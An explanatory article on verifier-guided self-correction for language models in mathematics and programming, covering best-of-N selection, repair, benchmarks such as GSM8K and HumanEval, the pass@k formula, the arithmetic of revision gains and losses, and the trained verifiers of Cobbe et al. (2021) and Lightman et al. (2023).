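# Verifier-guided self-correction in mathematics and code

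## How a model's answer can be checked and repaired

Verifier-guided self-correction is a family of methods for improving the answers of a language model (a program that writes text one small piece at a time) by checking what the model has written and acting on the result. Most of the research concerns mathematics and programming, because correctness is comparatively easy to check there. A word problem has one right number, a program can be tested by comparing its output with the right output, and software can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language. The checking happens while the model is in use, so any improvement requires extra computation on each question.

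A full system has five parts. The generator is the model that writes a candidate solution, and the verifier is whatever judges it. Feedback is the information about the attempt that goes back to the generator, which can range from the word "wrong" to an error message or a page of criticism. The reviser writes the new version and is usually the generator with a different prompt. The stopping rule determines when the system returns an answer, for example once the verifier passes it or after three rounds. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the loop into an initial response, feedback and refinement, and note that some systems revise without written feedback. Other systems check answers but have no reviser.

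### Selection and repair

Selection, also called best-of-N when N solutions are drawn, means drawing several solutions and returning the one the verifier scores highest, without revising any of them. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 96/16 = 6. Suppose a model, asked three times, answers 6, then 0.5 (it divided 8 dozen by 16 and forgot to convert the dozens), then 8. A good verifier gives the first solution the highest score, and the system returns it.

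Repair means rewriting a particular attempt, usually with feedback on it. For example, a model might be asked to write a program that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. Its first draft adds up all the odd numbers, so for the list [5, 8, 7, 1] it returns 13 instead of 12. The system gives the model the draft and the failed test, and the model adds the missing condition on position.

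Selection chooses among the N solutions the model has already generated, so it fails whenever all of them are wrong. Repair can produce a new solution that was not among them, but it can also make a correct solution wrong.

Of the four papers that set the terms of the subject, two tested selection, one by Cobbe and colleagues and the other *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023). The other two, *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) and *Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), tested repair. A gain from selection is evidence that a verifier can recognise a good solution, but not that a model can repair a bad one. Kamoi and colleagues therefore use "self-correction" only for repair, and treat voting and ranking as competing methods that repair should beat. Repair is about as old as selection in this literature. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin,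 Odena and colleagues (2021) had people supply the hints, and the share of programming tasks solved rose from 30% to 65% over four turns of dialogue.

### The benchmarks

Six public problem sets recur throughout the research.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, holds 12,500 problems from high-school competitions at five levels of difficulty, each with one final answer to compare with a key.
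- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, holds 164 handwritten Python tasks, with 7.7 tests each on average. The odd-numbers task above is one of them.
- MBPP, from Austin and colleagues, holds 974 short Python tasks at beginner level, with three tests each.
- APPS, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, holds 10,000 problems from programming websites, in introductory, interview and competition grades.
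- MiniF2F, from Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, holds 488 theorem statements in formal languages, from olympiads and from school and undergraduate courses.

All six date from 2021 and are now largely too easy for strong models. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that all four provers in its comparison solve the same 83% of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, and calls the benchmark saturated. When a model gets nearly everything right at the first attempt, attempts at repair can fix few errors but could break many correct answers.

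### What a verifier can certify

An answer key can be used to check a model's final answer but not the reasoning behind it. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. People with real questions also don't have an answer key, which is why feedback based on one is called oracle feedback.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they certify its behaviour only on those inputs. Another wrong draft for the odd-numbers task adds up every number at an even position, whether or not the number is odd. It correctly returns 12 on [5, 8, 7, 1] and 9 on [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], but on the third example in the task description, [30, 13, 24, 321], it returns 54 instead of 0. With only the first two tests, the verifier would have passed this wrong solution, an error called a false acceptance.

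Such cases are common enough to distort results. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by as much as 29%. On APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues inspected 12 solved problems that had only two tests each, and found that 8 of the passing programs were wrong. (That was still under 1% of all the two-test problems, because the model they used solved so few of them.)

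A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows under the rules of its logic. This is the strongest of the checks listed here, but it covers only the formal statement, which somebody had to translate from ordinary mathematics. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance does not establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the formal and informal versions disagreed for more than half of MiniF2F's problems, often because the formal one was easier, and that 16 problems were unprovable as written.

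Where no such tool exists, a second model, called a verifier, can be trained on labelled solutions to output a score. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model is trained to score each step. The great advantage of both is that they can score an ordinary written solution without an answer key. But the score is an estimate and doesn't prove that a solution is correct. As the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that the verifier will give a high score to a wrong one. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall once they drew more than 400 candidates per problem.

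Finally, the generator can check its own work when prompted to look for mistakes. This is called intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no outside information. The hope is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, but whatever caused an error in the draft may also cause the model to miss it in the review. Kamoi and colleagues identify producing reliable feedback as the bottleneck in self-correction.

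### Drawing more than once

Any method that calls a model several times should be compared with resampling, the simplest way to use the same amount of computation. In resampling, the model attempts the problem again without seeing its earlier attempts.

The standard measure of what resampling could achieve is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

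pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 67%, and on average it underestimates.

Pass@k measures how well a system would do with a perfect selector, and real selectors do worse. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the benchmark's own tests selected the answer, but only 44.5% when the selected answer was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

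Majority voting, or self-consistency, needs no verifier. The system samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while wrong solutions tend to reach different ones. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method requires that separate solutions can give the same answer, so it suits numbers much better than programs or proofs. It also depends on the errors being varied. If most samples omit the conversion from dozens, the vote returns 0.5, and more samples make that outcome more certain. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra sampling can reduce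 random error without reducing a systematic error the samples share.

Resampling until a solution passes a verifier has a different limit, because the verifier may accept wrong solutions. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observe that when this happens, drawing more samples does not lower the chance that a passing solution is wrong. Rejecting a correct solution does less harm, since the system can draw again.

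### The arithmetic of one revision

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision. Let *r* be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right, and *d* the damage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then

new accuracy = a + (1 − a)·r − a·d

The middle term counts the answers gained, and the last term counts the answers lost. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this accounting is exact and involves no model of how revision works. Reitich calls the gains correction and the losses corruption, while Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, call them repair and damage.

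Suppose a revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and damages 3% of right ones. Whether it raises overall accuracy depends on how accurate the model was before the revision.

| Accuracy before | Gained | Lost | Accuracy after | r/d needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 points | 1.5 points | 58.5% | 1 |
| 75% | 5.0 points | 2.25 points | 77.75% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.0 points | 2.7 points | 89.3% | 9 |
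| 95% | 1.0 point | 2.85 points | 93.15% | 19 |

The last column follows from setting gains equal to losses. If (1 − a)·r = a·d, then

r/d = a/(1 − a)

and revision helps only when r/d is larger than that. In the example r/d is about 6.7, so the same revision stops paying once accuracy passes 87%. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) turns the rule round into a threshold on the share of wrong or missing content, d/(r + d), which here is 13%. At 95% accuracy the condition becomes severe: no repair rate, not even 100%, can make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and considers it especially relevant to reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

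The table holds *r* and *d* fixed while accuracy changes, but in real systems they may change too. A better model's remaining errors may well be harder to repair. The rates also depend on the whole procedure, not just the model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again while showing it a worked solution to each by another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 40% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral was shown Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 80% of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

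Verifier errors affect both rates in the equation. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two factors. The repair rate is the chance that the verifier flags a wrong answer times the chance that the reviser then fixes it. The damage rate is the chance that the verifier flags a right answer times the chance that the reviser then makes it wrong. If the verifier flags half of the wrong answers and the reviser fixes 40% of those, the repair rate is the 20% used above. If the verifier flags 10% of the right answers and the reviser makes 30% of those wrong, the damage rate is the 3% used above.

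If the verifier is an oracle and the system stops as soon as an answer is correct, there are no false alarms, so *d* is zero and the new accuracy is a + (1 − a)·r. Accuracy cannot fall, however poor the reviser is. Even a reviser that guessed at random would improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions. An improvement under oracle feedback is therefore no evidence that a model can find its own mistakes, and this point was later central to the dispute over prompted self-correction.

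Proof checkers and sound unit tests offer much the same protection in practice, because a correct solution passes and ends the loop before a later revision can break it. With tests, however, a wrong program that passes also ends the loop and is never repaired. Resampling with the same stopping rule also protects correct solutions. Its *r* is the chance that a fresh attempt solves a problem the model has already failed, so with the same compute, repair is better than resampling only when feedback raises *r* above that chance.

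## Choosing among many solutions with a trained verifier: Cobbe et al. 2021

In 2021 even the largest language models failed many word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI first tried the usual remedy, finetuning (training an existing model further on examples of the task). Accuracy rose only slowly with model size. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as the 175 billion in the largest model they used.

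Cobbe et al. thought part of the trouble was that a model writes a solution one piece at a time and cannot go back, so an early mistake tends to ruin everything after it. They had the model write 100 solutions for each problem and trained a second model to pick one, rather than trying to repair flawed solutions.

### Training a verifier on final answers

The method requires problems with an answer key for training, but no key when the system is in use.

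1. Finetune the generator on the 7,500 training problems for two epochs, that is, two passes through the set.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem. Label each one correct if its final answer matches the key, and incorrect otherwise.
3. Train the verifier for one epoch on these roughly 750,000 labelled solutions. It takes a problem and a solution, and outputs the probability that the solution is correct.
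4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions, score them all, and return the one with the highest score.

Nobody has to read or mark the reasoning, which makes the labels cheap, though a right number reached by flawed reasoning counts as correct.

The verifier starts as a copy of the generator and remains a language model. Its score is its output for one reserved token, shifted and scaled by two extra parameters (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). During training, it also keeps learning to predict the text of the reference solutions, and the training objective is the sum of the loss on this task and the loss on the labels. This joint objective worked better than training on the labels alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a model that better understands how solutions are written can better tell good ones from bad.

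Cobbe et al. deliberately trained the generator for only two epochs. When they trained a model with 6 billion parameters for 100 epochs, its accuracy with a single guess kept improving almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. With repetition, the model became overconfident and its guesses covered fewer different approaches. A verifier can select a correct solution only if the generator produces one, so the generator with the best single-guess accuracy isn't the best one for this purpose.

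The solutions also had to show their working. When the 6-billion model gave only a final answer, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

### A gain worth thirty times the parameters

With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues describe this gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) estimate the improvement from the verifier at about 20%. Newer models have since surpassed these results. Liu and colleagues found that by 2023 GPT-4 solved 97% of GSM8K in one attempt.

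The smaller models used fewer parameters but more computation. If the computation per token is proportional to model size, writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model and scoring them with another takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the 175-billion-parameter model. The baseline had only one attempt, so the comparison doesn't show how much a plain majority vote over the same 100 solutions would have improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues introduced that method a year later.

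With small training sets, the verifier brought no benefit. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because it learned the right answers to the training problems faster than it learned what sound reasoning looks like. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to outperform finetuning.

### What the verifier had learned

Several of their experiments changed one part of the method at a time. One compared a verifier that gives a single score at the end of a solution with one that gives a score after every token. The second task is harder and noisier, since the verifier has to predict from a half-written solution whether it will end well, and this verifier did learn more slowly. But it finished ahead and was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit. Predicting at every token may push the model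 to follow the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. (The labels still come only from the final answer, unlike in the step-by-step marking of the next section.)

Dropout raised the accuracy of solution-level verifiers to about that of token-level ones, which gained only slightly. Dropout is a standard way to discourage memorising that switches off a random part of the network, here 20%, at each training update. The result supports the view that overfitting was the main weakness of using a single score per solution.

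More surprisingly, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The generator's size was bound to matter, because the generator determines whether there is a correct solution to find. But the small verifier still worked remarkably well, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues and don't check the solution thoroughly. In one of their examples, the verifier gave a high score to a solution that subtracted $400 from the price of the wrong jewel.

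Liu and colleagues found the opposite about size. They trained three small generators on 12.3 million word problems written by GPT-3.5, then trained verifiers on the generators' attempts at the GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set when the verifier chose among 48 solutions.

| | Generator, 125 million parameters | Generator, 350 million | Generator, 1.3 billion |
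|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one attempt | 63.1% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Verifier, 125 million | 68.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| Verifier, 350 million | 67.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| Verifier, 1.3 billion | 76.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier reached 76.1%, while the largest generator with the smallest verifier reached only 71.7%. This is probably because the three generators were nearly equal after so much training data (first row), so a bigger one had little to add. An early version of the largest generator solved 94% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so the main difficulty was choosing the correct solution. The generators in the 2021 experiments had only 7,500 problems to learn from and had more trouble finding a correct solution at all. If this explanation is right, the two results don't conflict, and extra size helps when it goes to the weaker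 of the two models.

The best pair also beat GPT-3.5 itself, which scored 77.4%. Training the verifier on more varied solutions, drawn from three stages of the generator's training instead of one, raised accuracy from 78.9% to 81.5%. Like their predecessors, Liu and colleagues doubted that the verifier was tracking the reasoning. Its running scores on one correct solution made little sense to a human reader, even though its final verdict was right.

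### Why more candidates eventually hurt

The accuracy of the 2021 system fell when it generated more than about 400 solutions per problem. Each extra candidate helps less as the number grows, while the risk keeps rising that the verifier will give a wrong solution the highest score, which the system will then return as its answer.

Suppose that one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution. The chance that a set contains at least one such solution is 10% for a set of 100, 33% for 400, and 96% for 3,200. With 3,200 solutions, the system therefore almost always returns a wrong answer, however many correct ones it has drawn.

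Cobbe and colleagues improved results by taking a majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions. With 100 candidates, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, a vote among about the top 30. In the example, 3,200 draws would include about three solutions that fool the verifier. These would rank first, but they would lose the vote if most of the other 27 agreed on the correct answer. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) also supports combining voting with verifier scores. In its tests on a 2024 high-school competition, votes weighted by verifier scores beat both plain voting and choosing the highest-scoring solution once there were eight or more solutions.

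A verifier can do more harm if it intervenes before the solutions are finished. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied beam search, in which the generator proposes several continuations at each step and the verifier decides which partial solutions survive. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH, using one kind of verifier trained on final answers and another trained on steps. They compared beam search with ordinary repeated sampling by counting the problems for which each method produced at least one correct finished solution.

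With a single finished solution, search was well ahead, by more than 20% with the step-trained verifier on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5%. On MATH, search with the verifier trained on final answers lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20% at 32.

The measure needs only one correct solution in the set, so a bad final choice cannot explain these losses. In 77% to 89% of the failures that Yu and colleagues traced, the generator produced workable partial solutions at every step, but the verifier discarded all the workable ones at some step. The losses were worst on hard problems, which are the main reason to search. For one model on MATH, search with 32 solutions trailed by 3% on the easiest level and 24% on the hardest. Adding some randomness to the selection made a workable partial solution more likely to survive.

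### The ceiling set by false acceptance

The same weakness limits a simpler system, one that draws solutions until the verifier accepts one. Let *p* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Of all the solutions drawn, a share p·t are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted. So

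share of accepted solutions that are correct = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

If a generator is right 20% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, 69% of the accepted solutions are correct (0.18/(0.18 + 0.08)). If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong solutions, that share rises to 96% (0.18/(0.18 + 0.008)).

As Stroebl and colleagues pointed out, drawing more solutions cannot raise these figures, because the first accepted solution has the same 69% chance of being correct whether it turns up on the first draw or the thousandth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of returning a correct solution within N draws as the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^N, where *s* is the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts (the denominator above).

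| Draws | At least one correct solution exists | Correct answer returned, f = 10% | Correct answer returned, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 94% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 96% |

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that an accepted solution is correct are the generator's own odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. A generator that is right 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. For 99% of accepted solutions to be correct, the verifier must be about 400 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. If it accepts 90% of correct solutions, it can accept no more than one in 440 wrong solutions.

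Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats all problems as equally hard. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran a test very close to the worked example. A one-billion-parameter model that was right 20.9% of the time wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K problems. An exact checker judged them, but Hou flipped a fixed share of its verdicts at random. With 10% flipped, the formula predicts about 70% accuracy, but the measured accuracy was 53.1%.

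With no flips, selection solved 77.2% of the problems, so nearly a quarter had no correct solution among the 32. Any solution the verifier accepted on those problems was wrong. Such problems lower the ceiling even when the generator's average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 20%, but with the verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, its ceiling drops from 69% to 43%.

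Hou's experiment also includes the comparison with voting that was missing in 2021. A majority vote over the same 32 solutions, without a verifier, scored 45.5%. The verifier beat the vote with 10% of its verdicts flipped, but scored only 28.7% with 30% flipped. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, about the same as taking one solution at random.

Real verifiers can be much worse than the one in the worked example. On 500 MATH problems, Iyengar found that eight language models acting as judges accepted an average of 93.1% of correct answers but also 50.7% of wrong ones. Consulting more judges helped little because they tended to accept the same wrong answers, and a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised acceptance of correct answers to 95.5% and of wrong ones to 53.4%, and the average ceiling stayed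 at about 72%. However, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts reduced false acceptance and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

A verifier's rejection of correct solutions also matters when the system makes only one attempt. Iyengar found that filtering single attempts through a verifier cut the share of issues resolved by an agent that fixes bugs in real software from 32.5% to 25.1%.

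A system that ranks solutions and returns the top one, as the 2021 system did, has a different accuracy limit. As the number of draws grows, its accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted solutions. In Iyengar's data, taking the top combined score from a panel of judges and trained scorers reached 86% to 93% on the MATH problems, while accepting and rejecting reached about 81%. On GPQA, the top score gave only about 43%, while one verdict from a single judge gave 46% to 49%. This also explains how accuracy could fall beyond 400 candidates, since with enough draws the highest-scoring solutions may be mostly wrong. Under the accept-or-reject formula, accuracy can level off but never decline.

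Better generators alone don't close the gap between producing a correct solution and choosing it. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of its own solutions. On programming problems, its accuracy levelled off as it used more computation. On competition mathematics, its accuracy stayed well below that of a perfect selector given the same solutions.

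### Weak generators and incomplete tests

In programming, the verifier is usually a set of tests. Stroebl and colleagues measured how much a cheap model can improve by trying again until its program passes, and whether it can match an expensive model this way. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to judge whether the programs were correct.

Among programs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. For several models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up. The errors were often simple. For example, one program was supposed to keep the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

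Iyengar, working partly from the same data, reports a seemingly opposite result. The chance that a *wrong* program passes HumanEval's tests rises with ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because the first depends on *p* as well as *f*. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one 90%, and every correct program passes. Then 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's errors are more often subtle enough to pass, but it makes so few that they form a smaller share of its passing programs.

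Wrong code that passes its tests can also do damage later, so Stroebl and colleagues asked how many attempts are worthwhile when that damage is counted. Their model of how Llama 3.1 8B performs on HumanEval shows why the number is small. About 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them in 87% of attempts. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them in 13%. Every correct program passes the tests, but so does a quarter of the wrong ones.

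A rejected attempt is evidence that the task is hard. The probability that it is hard is 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. After two rejections, a third attempt has about a 15% chance of producing a correct program that passes and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is better to stop after two attempts, even if computation is free.

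In the experiments, when the harm from a bug was set at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. When the harm was set higher, the best number could be zero. The risk rose much more slowly with repeated attempts for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. They used tests written by people. Tests written by a model may also reject correct programs, which their analysis leaves out.

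### Is checking easier than solving?

Cobbe and colleagues expected verifiers to work partly because they thought checking a solution was generally simpler than producing one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested that assumption in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), using 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks. They prompted each verifier, which had no special training in verification, to reason about a solution and then call it correct or incorrect.

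They judged each pairing by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. In the worked example above, that is 69% minus 20%, or 49 percentage points. Verifier accuracy alone can mislead because, if a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but doesn't improve on the generator.

To test whether the measure predicts real improvements, they ran 144 pairings in which the generator tried up to ten times until the verifier accepted. Pairings with higher predicted gains did improve more, and the predictions matched the results more closely with ten attempts than with three. However, because the measure pools easy and hard problems, it could overestimate accuracy, as happened in Hou's experiment, so it is safer to use it for ranking pairings.

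Models gained most when a model from a different family checked their work, less when the checker came from the same family, and least when they checked themselves. This was because a verifier accepted more of the generator's wrong solutions when its own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Strong solvers were no better at checking themselves than weak ones, and were more likely to accept their own errors.

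Training for reasoning raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average and made them better at checking solutions from other model families, but it reduced what they gained from checking their own. One possible reason is that such models already check their work as they solve a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

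Gains also depended on the kind of task. They were largest on Sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and a set of competition mathematics problems, and smaller on common-sense questions, science and social-science knowledge, and matrix multiplication. A completed Sudoku grid is much quicker to check than to fill in, but checking a matrix product means redoing most of the multiplication, and a model that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it. The 2021 assumption that checking a solution is easier than producing one therefore holds only for some tasks, and grade-school mathematics was a favourable place to test it.

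The verifier in Cobbe et al. (2021) began as a copy of its generator. Pairing a generator with a copy of itself produced the smallest gains in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but this verifier was then trained on about 750,000 of the generator's solutions, each marked against an answer key. A model that is only prompted to check itself has no such record of where it tends to go wrong.

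## Checking each step of a solution: Lightman et al. 2023

The verifiers of 2021 were outcome reward models (ORMs), trained on final answers alone, which is called outcome supervision. A process reward model (PRM) needs process supervision, in which someone marks every step of a solution. Step marks are expensive because a person has to read the working, but they show where a mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one.

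### A tie on grade-school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the system chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. That answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, compared with 22.3% for a plain majority vote.

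Lightman et al. also had people check the steps of solutions that reached the right answer. At least one step was wrong in 11.4% of the solutions chosen by plain voting, 4.4% of those chosen with the ORM and 3.5% of those chosen with the PRM. The last two figures are too noisy to show a difference between the ORM and the PRM. The ORM's figure falls to 0.6% if only errors found by both annotators count, and rises to 8.3% if one annotator is enough.

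One reason for the tie is that the ORM had learned a good deal about whether steps were correct. Its running predictions matched the human step marks 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may hold only where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer, as in grade-school arithmetic.

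The PRM was also unlikely to outperform the ORM, because it started as a copy of the ORM and was then trained on step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

### How PRM800K was made

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison using models built on GPT-4, problems from the harder MATH dataset, and about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough problems, they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set. The remaining 500, now usually called MATH500, became a standard test for later verifiers.

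People labeled each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral step is a doubtful case, such as one that is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The neutral label let Lightman and colleagues wait until the PRM was in use to decide how to count such steps.

The PRM learned from labels only up to the first incorrect step. Later labels are hard to interpret because a step can follow correctly from a wrong number. Stopping there also keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since both methods indicate whether every step is correct, and process supervision adds the location of the first mistake.

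Most of a model's wrong solutions contain obvious errors, and labelling those does little to improve a verifier. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM several times during data collection so that labellers kept seeing errors the latest version missed.

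### From step scores to one score

Choosing among solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues used the probability that every step is correct, computed by multiplying the step probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.98^10, or 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.30, the product falls to 0.25. One doubtful step therefore gives the whole solution a low score, which is appropriate because a single wrong step can invalidate a chain of reasoning.

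Multiplying the step scores also penalises length. A flawless 40-step solution with every step scored 0.98 gets 0.45, barely more than the 0.42 for a ten-step solution with one step scored 0.5 and the rest 0.98. Using the lowest step score instead removes this penalty, but doesn't account for how many steps are doubtful. In practice the choice mattered little. *Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges that the product is slightly biased against long solutions, and reports 78.2% accuracy with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Candidate solutions to the same problem probably don't differ enough in length for the bias to do much harm.

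### The large experiment and its confound

The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. Choosing among them with the PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM led at every number of candidates, and its lead grew with more candidates. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, accuracy started to fall after about 400 candidates. Weighting a vote by the PRM's scores did not noticeably improve the results further.

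These figures compare two complete systems that differed in more than the kind of supervision. The ORM trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large as PRM800K and with no solutions in common. Lightman and colleagues had selected PRM800K's solutions for difficulty. They couldn't train the ORM only on those solutions because so many had wrong answers, and mixing them into the ORM's data didn't help. Another problem was that final-answer labels count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

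### A fairer comparison with a model as the labeller

Having people label enough solutions to separate these factors would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM as a substitute for the labellers. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator, whose base model had taken about 200 times less computation to train than GPT-4. They then trained small verifiers on exactly the same solutions with three kinds of label:

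- a label from the large PRM for each step,
- a single label from the large PRM for the whole solution, and
- a single label from checking the final answer.

Verifiers trained on step labels did best at every training set size when choosing among 500 solutions. The training solutions were identical, and the large PRM supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, so the gap between those two can only come from the extra detail in the step labels. This is the paper's best evidence for process supervision. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also led to better results than final-answer checking, which suggests that correct answers reached through faulty reasoning had been harming the ORM.

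The same experiment helps explain the earlier tie between process and outcome supervision. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made.

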